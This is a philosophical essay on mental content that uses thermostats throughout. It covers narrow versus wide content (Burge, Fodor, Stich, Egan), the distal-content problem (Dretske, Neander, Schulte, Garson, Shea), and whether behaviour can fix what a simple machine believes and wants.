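Burge argued against "individualism", the thesis that your internal history and constitution fix the content of your mental states. He imagined a person who normally enters a certain state on seeing one visible property, but occasionally enters it on seeing another. If the second property had been the normal cause, the state would have had a different content. *Individualism, Computation and Perceptual Content* reports that Burge and others also claimed that David Marr's computational theory of vision identifies perceptual states partly by the perceiver's environment.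 Dennett points out that Burge's example has the same structure as the two-bitser, with two visible properties in place of two coins. He accepts Burge's conclusion but not Burge's assumption that a state always has one precise content.

Fodor took the other side in *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology*, where he discussed the view that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations, not to what they mean. The control unit, for example, compares 288 with 304 in the same way whether the 288 came from air or water.

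Stephen Stich proposed a related "principle of autonomy", quoted in Lancaster University's course notes *The Status of Folk Psychology 2*, that a person and their exact replica have all the same psychological properties. According to the notes, if psychology is autonomous and a belief's identity depends on context, that belief can't be part of a scientific explanation of behaviour.

Whether we should accept this depends on what we count as behaviour. The count of 288 explains why the control unit's output came on, without any mention of the room. But it doesn't explain why the house became warmer, since the same output would have filled the tank if the unit had been connected to that instead. To explain what a person does to the things around them, and not only how their muscles move, we also need the connection to those things.

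It is also hard to say what the narrow content would be. The control unit is in the same state in the house, in the tank and on the train, so the obvious candidate is "the A is too F". But this can't be true or false until we say what A and F are. A thermostat with only this belief could never be mistaken, and McCarthy's ascriptions helped in finding faults because the beliefs could be mistaken.

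### How people count beliefs

Stich didn't think our everyday notion of belief fits his principle. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, he tested that notion against the theory that two beliefs are the same if they have the same potential causes and effects, including links with other mental states, stimuli and behaviour.

In one of Stich's examples, Tom lives in our time and knows a few facts about Dwight Eisenhower, whom he has only heard called "Ike". Dick lives in Victorian England and knows a few facts about Reginald Angell-James, a public figure invented for the example who was also called "Ike". By coincidence, they have heard the same things, for example that Ike was a politician who played a lot of golf. Tom and Dick would say the same sentences and draw the same conclusions from them, yet most people Stich asked were inclined to say that they have different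 beliefs, because their beliefs are about different men. If Angell-James didn't play golf, Dick's belief is false even though Tom's is true.

The difference can also lie in how other people use a word. As Stich tells it, Americans and the British swap the meanings of "chicory" and "endive". John, an American, and Robin, an Englishman, know almost nothing about salad, but each has heard that "chicory" is bitter and refuses it at dinner. People were strongly inclined to say that John and Robin don't have the same belief, though they were also somewhat inclined to say that they do. If they had to report Robin's belief in Chinese, nearly everyone would use the Chinese word for endive.

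In other cases, people ignore causal differences that the theory treats as important. If a blind person and a sighted person both believe a friend who tells them that a cat is in the next room, we would normally say that they believe the same thing, even though the sighted person could also have formed the belief by looking. This case resembles replacing a thermostat's sensor, while the case of the two Ikes resembles connecting one control unit to two different things.

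Whether we say that someone has a belief can depend on the context. Peter, who is colour-blind without knowing it, puts a green Christmas ball in the box for red ones, and a colleague says that Peter can't really believe it is red. In another story, Peter starts work at a chemical factory, where he has to pull the red lever if the alarm sounds. When it does, papers are covering the red lever and he pulls a large green one. Here it is natural to say that he believed the green lever was red.

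Stich's evidence is informal, consisting of his own judgements and those of people he asked. One noted psychologist disagreed with the majority about Ike, and Stich warned that such judgements can change when we rephrase the question. Still, he doesn't need much precision to show that people often care what a belief is about, even when nothing inside the believer depends on it.

Beliefs that we express with words like "I" and "here" show why two thermostats in two cold rooms are a harder case than they seemed. If two people with lottery tickets each think "I have won", we naturally explain why both go to the pay-off window by saying that they believe the same thing. If two presidential candidates each think "I will be the next president", we are inclined to say that they have different beliefs, because they can't both be right. The two thermostats believe the same thing in the way the ticket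 holders do. But if one room is actually warm and its sensor is faulty, one belief is true and the other false, so we also need to distinguish the beliefs by room.

Stich argues in *A Content Theory of Belief* that when we say what someone believes, we relate their state to one we might have ourselves and would express with the same sentence. This fits the reconnected thermostat, because we might say "The room is too cold" about the room but not about the tank. It fits less well in another respect, because a thermostat believes so little else. Stich describes Mrs. T, an old woman who had lost most of her memory. She could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but no longer knew what assassination or death was. Almost everyone Stich asked denied that she believed McKinley was assassinated. By this standard, a thermostat shouldn't have beliefs about cold. But we don't apply the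 standard consistently, since we readily say that a turkey at Christmas believes it is about to be fed.

### A fixed function and a changing content

Frances Egan takes a position between these two sides in *How to Think about Mental Content*. She thinks a computational theory identifies a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes, and that this function stays the same in any surroundings. In Marr's theory, for example, part of the visual system smooths an array of light intensities and calculates how fast they change across the image. The same mechanism could help an animal hear if its input came from the ears.

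For our control unit, the function is the switching rule stated purely in counts, with limits at 304 and 336. Egan would call these numbers "mathematical contents", and they are the same for the house, the tank and the train. She distinguishes them from "cognitive contents", such as edges in a scene or the temperature of a room, which we assign to show how computing the function helps with a particular task.

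Egan's main illustration is a mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of objects and help an organism to see. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism has states that vary with shadows and also help an organism to see. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers both edges and shadows. Each planet then needs an appendix to explain how this relates to seeing, and sales on Earth fall. Egan argues that we choose contents partly for the convenience of an audience. A company that sold one control unit for rooms, tanks and trains might print "input low" in the manual, but a family using the unit to heat their living room would rather read "room too cold".

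Egan develops this view in her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. Her summary of the book, *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, makes three claims:

- Calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between it and what it represents.
- The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
- We always have practical reasons for ascribing content, which is a "gloss" on features of the mind that don't themselves involve content.

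For Egan, a complete theory also includes what she calls an ecological component, which describes how the internal states normally correlate with things outside. In our case, the count rises with the temperature of the air, and the furnace warms the air. Together with the function, these facts explain why the room stays near 20 °C, and Egan thinks the explanation doesn't require ascribing any content. Ascribing content lets us sort what the machine does into successes and mistakes. If someone puts a lamp under the sensor, the control unit computes its function perfectly while the room gets cold, and we call this a mistake because we wanted a warm room.

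This gives Egan a reply to both Burge and Fodor. She accepts, in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999), that psychologists often ask questions about an organism and its environment, such as how the organism sees the depth of a scene. But she argues that they can answer these questions with narrowly individuated states if they add facts about the environment. Because these states don't have their contents essentially, she doesn't need a narrow kind of content for them.

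Egan's function stays the same when we reconnect the control unit, but McCarthy saw that the belief stays the same when we replace the sensor, which can change the function. The digital thermostat turns on the heat when its input is below 304, and the one with a thermistor does so when its input is above 13.1 kΩ, yet we ascribe the same belief to both. If Egan is right that the belief is a gloss, it stays the same across thermostats because their owners all want to know the same thing about them.

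Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, thinks that Egan begs the question. Even if the eye and the ear computed the same function, their states might still differ in kind because they represent different things. Orlandi points out that an aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures. The barometer could also support Egan, because we naturally describe it as one instrument with several uses. But Orlandi is right that Egan can't show that content is inessential just by classifying machines by the function they compute. Someone who classifies them by their jobs, as a shop probably would, will count the thermostat and the tank controller as different kinds of machine.

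Another objection is that the function itself may depend on the connections. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* discusses an electrical gate that we can interpret as computing either OR or AND. Suppose two houses, each with two rooms, use identical gates to control their furnaces. The gate's output voltage is high when at least one input is high, and low otherwise. In the first house, each room's sensor gives a high voltage when the room is cold, and the furnace runs on a high voltage, so it runs when either room is cold. In the second house, the sensors give a low voltage for cold and the furnace runs on a low voltage, so it runs only when both rooms are cold. To explain when the heat comes on, we need to interpret the gate as computing OR in the first house and AND in the second.

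Shagrir suggests that what the voltages represent, such as cold in one of the rooms, determines which function the gate computes. Egan could avoid this conclusion by describing the gate only in terms of high and low voltages, since that description is the same in both houses. But that description wouldn't determine whether the gate computes OR or AND, and she wanted the mathematical function to be part of the theory, not the gloss.

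## Is the thermostat's state about the room, the nearby air or its own sensor?

Someone puts a lit candle on a shelf below the thermostat. The air around the sensor warms to 24 °C, so the furnace stays off even though the room is at 16 °C. We could say that the thermostat falsely believes the room is too hot. We could also say that it correctly registers the warm air nearby, or the position of its own metal strip, and that the only mistake was made by the person who put the candle there.

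Philosophers call conditions at the sensor proximal and conditions further out in the world distal. The difference is one of degree, since the air beside the wall is further out than the strip but closer in than the room. Whether the thermostat is in error depends on how far out we place the content of its state. Suppose that on another day there is no candle, but a child has pushed the end of the strip to the warm side while the room is at 16 °C:

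| Content of the state | Candle below the sensor | Strip pushed out of place |
|---|---|---|
| the room is too hot | false | false |
| the air around the sensor is too hot | true | false |
| the strip's end is more than 0.1 mm to the warm side | true | true |

A family shivering at 16 °C will probably take the thermostat's state to be about the room. An electrician might take it to be about the nearby air, because that content is false only when the thermostat itself needs repair. Content about the sensor is almost useless for finding faults, because it is true whenever the thermostat is in this state, unless the switch is broken.

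Asking what the thermostat is for, as Dennett did with his coin detector, doesn't help much. Its makers wanted it to respond to the room, and they achieved this by making it respond to the air around it, which they did by making the strip bend, so all three responses are part of its job. The philosopher Karen Neander accepted the same point about animals. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar quotes her view that if evolution selected a visual system for doing one thing by doing another, it selected the system for both.

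### Bacteria steered by magnets

In *Misrepresentation*, Fred Dretske (1986) wanted to explain how a state could be wrong about the world without getting its meaning from a designer. His argument, as Feser (2010) summarizes it, begins with a doorbell that rings because of a short circuit. The ring is mistaken only because the bell's function is to signal that someone is pushing the button. We give the bell this function, as we do with Dennett's coin detector, but Dretske suggested that biological needs might supply functions that don't come from us.

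His example is a kind of marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets, which line it up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards to the north, so by swimming north along it the bacterium goes deeper, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can make the bacterium swim up into that water and die.

Whether the bacterium has made a mistake about where the oxygen is depends on the function of its magnets. If their function is to indicate water without oxygen, it has. But if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets worked perfectly, and the experimenter changed the field so that it no longer pointed toward safe water. Similarly, the candle makes the temperature of the air near the thermostat differ from that of the room.

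Real magnetic bacteria are more complicated. Kopp (2008) explains in *The identification and interpretation of fossil magnetotactic bacteria* that they line up with the field passively. This probably helps them by letting them search for suitable chemical conditions along one line rather than in every direction. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* reports bacteria from a pond on Cape Cod that swim towards magnetic south when there is a lot of oxygen, the opposite of what biologists expected in the northern hemisphere. So these bacteria respond to oxygen as well as to magnetism. Dretske's argument needs only a simpler organism with one way of detecting what matters to it.

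Dretske gave up on finding a definite answer for such an organism. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson quotes Dretske's conclusion that there is "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level". The same problem applies to an ordinary thermostat, which has one sensor.

### Two routes to one condition

Dretske thought there is a stronger case that an organism represents something if it has two ways of detecting it. In Garson's illustration, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Either the image on its retina or the noise in its ears is enough to produce a certain internal state. The state can't be about the image or the noise, because each can produce it without the other, whereas the snake is the source of both.

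To apply this to the thermostat, suppose a manufacturer builds one with three sensors and puts them by the window, above the shelf and beside the door. The thermostat sorts the three readings and uses the middle one. For comparison, the table also gives the average:

| Situation | Window | Shelf | Door | Middle reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room at 18 °C | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
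| Room at 18 °C, candle below the shelf sensor | 18 | 30 | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| Room at 23 °C, broken wire at the window | −40 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 2 |
| Room at 18 °C, candles below two sensors | 18 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 26 |

A single candle or broken wire no longer puts this thermostat in the wrong state. Either would do so if the thermostat averaged its sensors' readings, so the way it combines the readings matters as well as the number of sensors. Here, any two sensors that read cold can put the thermostat into its "too cold" state, whatever the third one does, so each pair is a separate way of producing that state.

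McCarthy's claim about constancy compared different thermostats, and in the family's case an electrician had to replace the sensor. A thermostat with three sensors has a similar stability within a single machine. If the shelf sensor fails in January and someone repairs it before the door sensor fails in March, the same state tracks the room's temperature throughout. The state's content can't be that the shelf sensor is cold, because in January the state occurred at the right times without that sensor.

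Dretske saw the obvious objection that the rat's state might be about either the image or the noise. Similarly, the thermostat's "too hot" state might mean that the window and shelf sensors are hot, or the window and door sensors, or the shelf and door sensors. This content is proximal, and it is true even when two candles heat the sensors and make the thermostat keep a cold room cold.

His answer was that some animals can learn new signs. If the rat learns to recognize a rattlesnake by smell, its state has three possible causes, and it may later acquire a fourth. No fixed list of the sensations that cause the state will stay correct throughout the rat's life, but the state is about snakes the whole time. A thermostat could learn in a similar way if its program compared a spare sensor in the hall with the others for a month and began to use it because the readings usually matched.

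One objection to this answer is that the list of causes is still finite at any given moment, and it's unclear why the content of a thermostat's state today should depend on what the thermostat might learn next month. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't make misrepresentation possible. Garson thinks Dretske was right but explained himself badly. On Garson's account, content follows function. The rat has a mechanism for responding to whatever sensations learning recruits, but none for responding to the particular sensations on today's list, so the list isn't the content even today. This defense helps only machines that learn, because a thermostat with three fixed sensors does have a mechanism for responding to exactly those three.

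### Better sensors, or sensors in better places?

Dan Lloyd tried to use several routes without bringing in learning. *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa 1994) describes his main example, Squint, a simple creature that must move towards light to survive. Squint has two light detectors that occasionally fire in the dark, and it moves forward only when both fire together. For Lloyd, Squint's signal to move represents the most probable single event, given the signal, that would set off both detectors. He expected this to be a light in the region that both detectors cover.

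Lloyd justified the second detector partly by its effect on reliability. Suppose each of the thermostat's three sensors gives a wrong reading 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least two are wrong at once is then 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. Aizawa objects that evolution could have made Squint just as reliable by giving it one better detector. Similarly, a single sensor that was wrong 2 percent of the time would be more reliable than the three together, and it is hard to see why we should be more willing to say that the less reliable thermostat represents the room.

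One reply is that, in the candle example, even a perfect sensor above the shelf would register 30 °C, because the air there is at 30 °C. Better sensors reduce errors about the air around them. Sensors in different places also reduce errors that arise because the air in one spot isn't typical of the room. Three sensors side by side above the same candle would be no better than one at reducing this second kind of error. Aizawa makes a related objection to Lloyd, that a creature would meet Lloyd's conditions even if its two detectors covered no smaller a region than one did.

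Aizawa has a more damaging objection to Lloyd's rule for choosing the content. Light from a lamp has to reach Squint's detectors before it can set them off, so given the signal, it is more probable that the light arrived than that the lamp is on. By Lloyd's rule, the signal is therefore about the arrival of the light. In the thermostat, the "too cold" state guarantees that at least two sensors have low readings, but it only makes it likely that the room is cold. The most probable cause will always be one close to the sensor.

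Aizawa also arranges dominoes so that the last one falls only if two others fall, and those two fall only if an earlier one does. This satisfies Lloyd's conditions, particularly if the last domino starts a motor, but Aizawa doesn't think its fall represents anything. Similarly, our three sensors may show which content would suit the thermostat's state, if it has any, without showing that it has any.

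### Constancy

A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies towards you, though its image on your retina grows. White paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room. Psychologists call these effects perceptual constancies. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge uses them to separate perception from simpler kinds of sensitivity. He holds that a sensory state represents something only if a constancy mechanism produces it.

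An ordinary thermostat has no such mechanism. A given temperature at the sensor always moves the strip by the same amount, and nothing corrects for candles or draughts. Burge would therefore say that the thermostat's state doesn't perceptually represent the room, the air or the strip. Burge is concerned with animals' perceptual systems, so three thermometers and a rule for combining them might not meet the requirement either.

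A machine can have something like constancy with only one sensor. Suppose a thermostat's display, when lit, warms the sensor by two degrees, and the program subtracts two degrees at those times. A reading of 18 with the display off then produces the same state as a reading of 20 with it on. This helps answer another of Aizawa's objections to Lloyd, that someone deaf in one ear can still hear a trumpet and not just the vibration of an eardrum. Having several ears or thermometers is only one way to get the same state from different proximal conditions.

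Kim Sterelny also appealed to constancy in *The Representational Theory of Mind* (1990). In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), he distinguished animals that detect something by a single cue from animals that track it by several. An ordinary thermostat only detects, while the one with three sensors does a little tracking, though all its cues are of the same kind. Dennett's imagined thermostat, which could also see people shivering and hear them complain, would be a better example of tracking.

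Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, uses constancy to explain why perception is about distal things. His example is a toad hunting worms. Certain cells in the toad's brain become active when something small and elongated moves lengthwise past it. If the object is one centimetre high, its image on the retina covers 2 degrees when it is far away and 32 degrees when it is close, but the same cells respond. Schulte argues that no single pattern on the retina is present every time the cells respond, and that the object is the only cause always present in normal cases.

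Schulte knew that someone could still list the retinal patterns and join them with "or", so he added that the content is the most natural, meaning the least disjunctive, of the normal causes. If several natural causes remain, the content is the most immediate of them. Our thermostat with three sensors then seems to represent the room, because we need an "or" to list its pairs of sensors but not to describe the room. With one sensor, we can describe the strip, the nearby air or the room without an "or", so the thermostat seems to represent the strip, which is the most immediate cause. But Schulte's theory covers only perceptual representations, so he could deny that an ordinary thermostat has any.

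Garson objects that Schulte's argument for constancy mechanisms is just Dretske's argument for any mechanism that turns many sensory inputs into one state. As Garson understands them, constancy mechanisms work within a single sense, so they don't cover a rat that both sees and hears a snake. He also finds the preference for natural causes ad hoc and prefers Dretske's appeal to learning. Schulte (2022) defends his solution against these criticisms in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*. For thermostats, Garson's more general version seems better, because it would be odd if a second thermometer could help determine what the state is about but a microphone couldn't.

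Balthazar points out that on Schulte's theory the constancy mechanism must actually have operated in the period that gave the system its function. If a toad's ancestors had only ever met worms at one distance, the same retinal pattern would have been present every time, and the mechanism wouldn't have ruled out that pattern as what the toad's state represents. Similarly, suppose a manufacturer had tested the thermostat only in a laboratory with perfectly mixed air. The room, the nearby air and the sensor would always have been at the same temperature, so the test results wouldn't show whether the thermostat was meant to follow the temperature of the room or of the sensor.

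### Starting from what the machine achieves

All these accounts begin with what causes a state, but we could begin with what the machine achieves. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a squirrel that goes after the nuts in a bird feeder, loses its balance in the wind, recovers, climbs over a guard and gets them. Shea calls an outcome robust if a system produces it in response to a range of inputs and under a range of relevant external conditions.

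An ordinary thermostat easily meets the requirement about external conditions, because it keeps the room near 20 °C on mild and frosty days, and after someone has left a window open. The requirement about inputs is harder to meet. Shea considers a mechanism that enters the same state at 19.5, 20 and 20.5 °C. He denies that these are different inputs, because the mechanism treats them all alike. An increase in light that produced the same state would be a different input. By this standard, a thermostat that turns on the heat at 16 and at 18 °C is responding to only one kind of input.

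But the outcome we care about is a room near 20 °C, not a lit furnace. The thermostat produces it by turning the heat on after a low reading and off after a high one. Shea's definition seems to allow us to count these readings as different inputs that lead to the same outcome, so it isn't clear that the ordinary thermostat fails. The thermostat with three sensors has a stronger case because it can also reach that outcome from different combinations of readings.

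Shea counts a robust outcome as one of a system's "task functions" if natural selection, learning or the survival of the organism has stabilized it, or if someone designed the system to produce it. He then sets designed systems aside, because their functions depend on what their designers intended. He explains a state's content by whichever of its relations to the surroundings help the system perform its task. If the thermostat's task is to keep the room comfortable, the most important relation is between its state and the room's temperature. When the candle breaks this relation, the thermostat fails at its task, even though the strip still bends correctly.

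On another approach, what a state represents depends only on the behaviour it produces. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau discusses monkeys that run up trees when they hear a certain alarm call. The call represents a leopard because running up a tree is appropriate when there is a leopard. By the same reasoning, the thermostat's state is about the room even if it has only one sensor, because turning on the furnace is appropriate when the room is cold, not whenever the strip has moved. This fits the way people talk about thermostats better than the constancy accounts do.

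It has trouble with even more distant conditions, however. Heating a cold room is pointless if nobody is coming home, so the state might mean that the occupants will soon need heat. For the monkeys, survival at least limits which conditions count as appropriate. For the thermostat, the limit depends on what its owners want, and most owners have never had to decide whether they want it to respond to a cold room or to a cold family.

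### Neander's chain of information

Neander agreed with Schulte that a state is about whatever the mechanism producing it has the function of responding to, but she used a different rule to choose among the candidates. A worm reflects light, the light forms an image on the toad's retina, and the image activates cells in the toad's brain. Neander observed that the image carries information about the worm but not the other way round, presumably because a worm can be present when no toad is looking. Her rule is that if one candidate carries information about another but the second doesn't carry information about the first, the second is the content. This selects the worm over the retinal image without requiring constancy, so it might work for a thermostat with one sensor.

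However, a thermostat stays on its wall, so the room's temperature always has a strip to affect. If the room is at 16 °C, the strip is very probably on the cold side, and if the strip is on the cold side, the room is very probably cold. Both inferences can fail, since a candle can bend the strip without warming the room, and a bag of frozen peas held against the sensor can keep the strip straight in a hot room. The room's temperature and the strip's position are about equally reliable indicators of each other, so Neander's rule doesn't clearly select either.

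Neander's rule can also make a perception about something too distant from the perceiver. Schulte imagines an insect that turns red when it has eaten potassium, and toads that evolved to catch red insects because they need potassium. Redness carries information about potassium, so by Neander's rule the toad's perception is about potassium-rich food, although she wanted perception to be about surface properties such as colour and shape. Garson replies that all sides agree that the toad's state is about the insect, and disagree only about which property it represents the insect as having.

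His reply wouldn't help with a similar problem about the thermostat. In an otherwise unheated house, a cold room may be a good sign of cold weather, but cold weather is a poor sign of a cold room because the heating may already be on. If the thermostat also has the function of responding to the weather by responding to the room, Neander's rule makes its state about the weather. The weather isn't a property of the room, so this disagreement is about distance. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that recent informational theories generally have difficulty placing content at the right distance because they rely on information alone.

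### A longer proximal condition

Adding sensors rules out the content "the shelf sensor is cold", but the thermostat's state still depends on its sensors as a group. Balthazar uses a simple mechanism from the study of colour to show that the same is true of visual constancy.

Suppose a white surface that reflects all the light falling on it is next to a grey one that reflects half. Under light of intensity 6, they send intensities of 6 and 3 to the eye. If the light fades to 3, they send 3 and 1.5. A visual system that responded to each intensity separately would see both surfaces darken. One that treated the brightest region as white and judged the rest by comparison would see white and grey both times, because the white surface is still twice as bright as the grey one.

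This mechanism gets the colours right by responding to a proximal relation, one between regions of the incoming light. The relation is present whenever the system correctly sees white, but it can also occur when the surface is not white. If light of intensity 3 falls on the white surface and light of intensity 9 on the grey one, the eye receives 3 from the white surface and 4.5 from the grey one, and the system sees the grey surface as white. We can call this an illusion, or say that the system has correctly registered the brightest region.

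The middle reading of our three sensors is a similar case. The thermostat enters its "too cold" state when that reading falls below 19 °C, a condition we can state without an "or". If candles heat two of the sensors in a room at 18 °C, the middle reading is 30 °C, and the thermostat responds as it would in a hot room. It responds to the room only through this reading. With more sensors, someone would have to light more candles to make the middle reading differ from the room's temperature, but it would still be possible.

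Schulte could reply that the temperature of a room is a more natural property than the middle of three readings. Balthazar doubts that such a reply works for colour. The colour of a surface depends on how much energy its electrons need to move between levels, which is a relation too. We could describe colour more simply as a disposition to reflect certain light, but surfaces have that disposition for many different physical reasons, and philosophers disagree about whether such properties are natural.

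The reply is weaker still for thermostats. The air near a window may be at 17 °C and the air near the ceiling at 22 °C, so "the room is at 19 °C" already summarizes many local temperatures. On the middle reading, the thermostat's state is about a cruder summary of fewer of them. It is hard to see why one summary should be a natural property and the other not.

A proximal description of a thermostat that learns to use new sensors is more awkward but still possible. The thermostat's state occurs when the median reading of the sensors it currently uses is low. The program's test for adding a sensor may also be proximal, if it adds sensors whose readings usually agree with those of its existing sensors. We need to mention the room only to explain why an engineer would choose that test. Sensors in different places that keep agreeing are probably all responding to the room, and the engineer's customers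 wanted the room to be warm.

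## Can behaviour settle what a simple machine believes and wants?

Even if we agree that a thermostat's state is about the room and not the air at the sensor, we still have to decide what temperature it wants the room to have. Most people would look at the dial, but a dial can be wrong, and some systems, such as toads, don't have one. We might hope to find out what a system's goal is just by watching what it does.

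### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to restore the idea of purpose, which had fallen out of favour in science. They proposed to study an object only by its output and the relation of that output to its input, leaving out its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in space or time with another object or event.

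They held that only some machines are purposeful in this sense. A roulette wheel's designer wants it to be purposeless. A clock has a use, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. A target-seeking torpedo does move towards one, so they considered it intrinsically purposeful. It works by negative feedback, meaning that its distance from the goal controls what it does next. A thermostat works this way too.

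A machine guided by feedback can still miss its target. If it overshoots and then overcorrects, it may swing more and more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, who spill a glass of water because their hands swing so much on the way to the mouth. We would still say that such a patient was trying to drink. So a goal can't simply be whatever condition the behaviour ends in, and we need some other way to identify it.

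"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" holds that the purpose of a person's voluntary act is "a physiological fact" and not a matter of interpretation, because when we decide to drink, we select the purpose and the muscles follow. It says only that a machine's behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal.

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked this definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that "correlation" ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relationship, and he found it hard to pick out the goal of anything inanimate without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A working thermostat, for example, brings the room close to 20 °C, but it also uses gas, runs up a bill and wears out its contacts. Perhaps we call the warm room its goal only because we want a warm room. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful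 Behavior* that there seemed to be little in the original paper "to which he does not emphatically object".

Feedback excludes some of these candidates. The thermostat can't be correcting the size of the gas bill, for example, because the bill has no effect on its sensor. *Analysis of Purposive Systems* goes further and argues that a natural control system can be organized only around the effects of its actions on its own inputs, since those inputs contain every consequence that can matter to it. By this standard, the thermostat's goal is a certain reading at its sensor. But a thermostat with a bad sensor can keep its reading near 20 while the room is too hot, and the family will not agree that it has achieved its goal.

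### The sensor that reads low

Suppose a thermostat's dial is set to 20 °C and its sensor always reads two degrees low. It turns the heat on when the reading falls below 19 °C, which happens when the room falls below 21 °C, and off when the reading rises above 21 °C, which happens when the room rises above 23 °C. A second thermostat has an accurate sensor and its dial set to 22 °C. It also turns the heat on when the room falls below 21 °C and off when the room rises above 23 °C.

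| Room | Reading, faulty thermostat | Reading, sound thermostat | Heat, in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 18 | 20 | on |
| 22 °C | 20 | 22 | stays as it was |
| 24 °C | 22 | 24 | off |

We would naturally say that the faulty thermostat wants the room at 20 and is mistaken about the temperature, while the sound one wants it at 22 and is right. But someone who saw only the room temperature and the furnace could explain either machine in either way.

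In fact there are indefinitely many explanations. Let T be the room's temperature, s the set point, and e the sensor's error, which is −2 for a sensor that reads two degrees low. With a gap of one degree on either side, the heat goes on when

T + e < s − 1, or T < (s − e) − 1,

and off when T > (s − e) + 1. The behaviour therefore tells us that s − e is 22 and nothing more about either number. A thermostat that wants 25 and has a sensor that reads three degrees high would fit just as well.

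Behaviour is a better guide to the coarser belief that McCarthy ascribed. When their rooms are at 20 °C, both thermostats call for heat, and we would say that each believes its room is too cold. Their behaviour doesn't show whether that belief is true. The sound thermostat's belief is true, but the faulty one's is false, because its room is already at the temperature on the dial.

The dial is the obvious further evidence, but someone might have fitted it crookedly. We should then consider a third machine, which has a good sensor and switches at 21 and 23 °C, but whose dial points to 20 when it should point to 22. A display that shows the reading would distinguish all three:

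| Thermostat | Dial | Display when the room is at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| bad sensor | 20 | 18 |
| no fault | 22 | 20 |
| crooked dial | 20 | 20 |

The older thermostat with a coil has no display, only a gap between two contacts, and either a bent coil or a crooked dial could produce the same gap. If we opened the case, we would see where the coil was, but we would need the manufacturer's drawings to know where it should be.

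Although a digital thermostat stores its limits separately from its temperature reading, even complete knowledge of its circuit doesn't tell us whether it misreads the temperature or wants a warmer room, unless we also know what its designers meant the numbers to stand for. In a room at 20 °C, the faulty thermostat compares a count of 288 with a lower limit of 304, while the sound one compares 320 with 336. But 304 means 19 °C only because the designers intended 16 counts to the degree, starting from zero. Someone who thought the scale started two degrees higher would take 304 to mean 21 °C, and would conclude that the faulty thermostat was working properly and wanted the room at 22 °C.

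The family may not need to decide. If they want the room at 20, they can turn either dial down by two degrees. The difference matters if they call an electrician, because a new sensor would bring the room with the faulty thermostat down to 20 but leave the room with the sound one at 22.

With a more capable machine, further behaviour could help show whether it is misreading the temperature or has a different goal. Dennett imagined a thermostat with an ear, so someone could tell it that the room was really at 22 °C. If it wanted 20, it would turn the heat off, and if it wanted 22, it wouldn't need to change anything. Watching an ordinary thermostat can't settle the question, because it has no other source of information that could conflict with its sensor.

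### Working out beliefs from a known goal

If we already know a machine's goal, we can learn something about its beliefs from its behaviour. The computer scientists Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz developed a method for doing this from the ideas of McCarthy and Newell. In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling* (1994), they asked how a machine's program or mechanism is connected to its beliefs, and when we can treat something as having beliefs at all.

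In *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, they illustrate the method with a robot looking for a small can, which is at one of three places, A, B or C. The robot can recognize the can from two metres away. The description of the robot has these parts:

- Its local state is the information it has, here its position and whether it has seen the can.
- The possible worlds are all those in which it would be in that local state. Until it sees the can, there are three. The robot knows whatever is true in all of them, as in Rosenschein's theory.
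- The plausible worlds are the possible ones that it takes into account. If these are the worlds with the can at A and at B, it believes that the can is in one of those two places.
- Its utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. If the robot travels x metres to reach the can, the utility is 30 − x.
- Its decision criterion is a rule for choosing when different plausible worlds would give different outcomes. One such rule, maximin, chooses the plan with the best worst case.

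Suppose the robot believes that the can is at A or B, and considers going to A first and then, if the can isn't there, to B. A is about 11 metres away and B is another 4 metres from A, so this plan has a utility of 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B. Under maximin, the plan's value is the lower of these, 15.

Brafman and Tennenholtz then assume that the robot always follows the plan its criterion ranks highest, given its plausible worlds. They call this the agency hypothesis. To ascribe beliefs, we look for a set of plausible worlds that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. In their example, the robot sets off to the left, between A and B. If it believed the can was in one place, it would go straight there. If it believed the can was at B or C, it would head further right, and if it considered all three places plausible, it would go up the middle. So we conclude that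 it believes the can is at A or B. We can also predict that it will keep going until it is near enough to see which, and turn right if it sees the can at B.

This prediction requires an assumption about how beliefs change. If we could ascribe completely new beliefs at every step, the old ones wouldn't help us predict anything. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that after a new observation, the robot keeps the plausible worlds that are compatible with the observation, if there are any. They prove that we can ascribe beliefs that change in this way to a machine that forgets nothing and meets some other conditions, provided we can ascribe beliefs to it at the start and after each observation that contradicts all its plausible worlds. The machine's program may contain nothing that resembles belief or belief revision.

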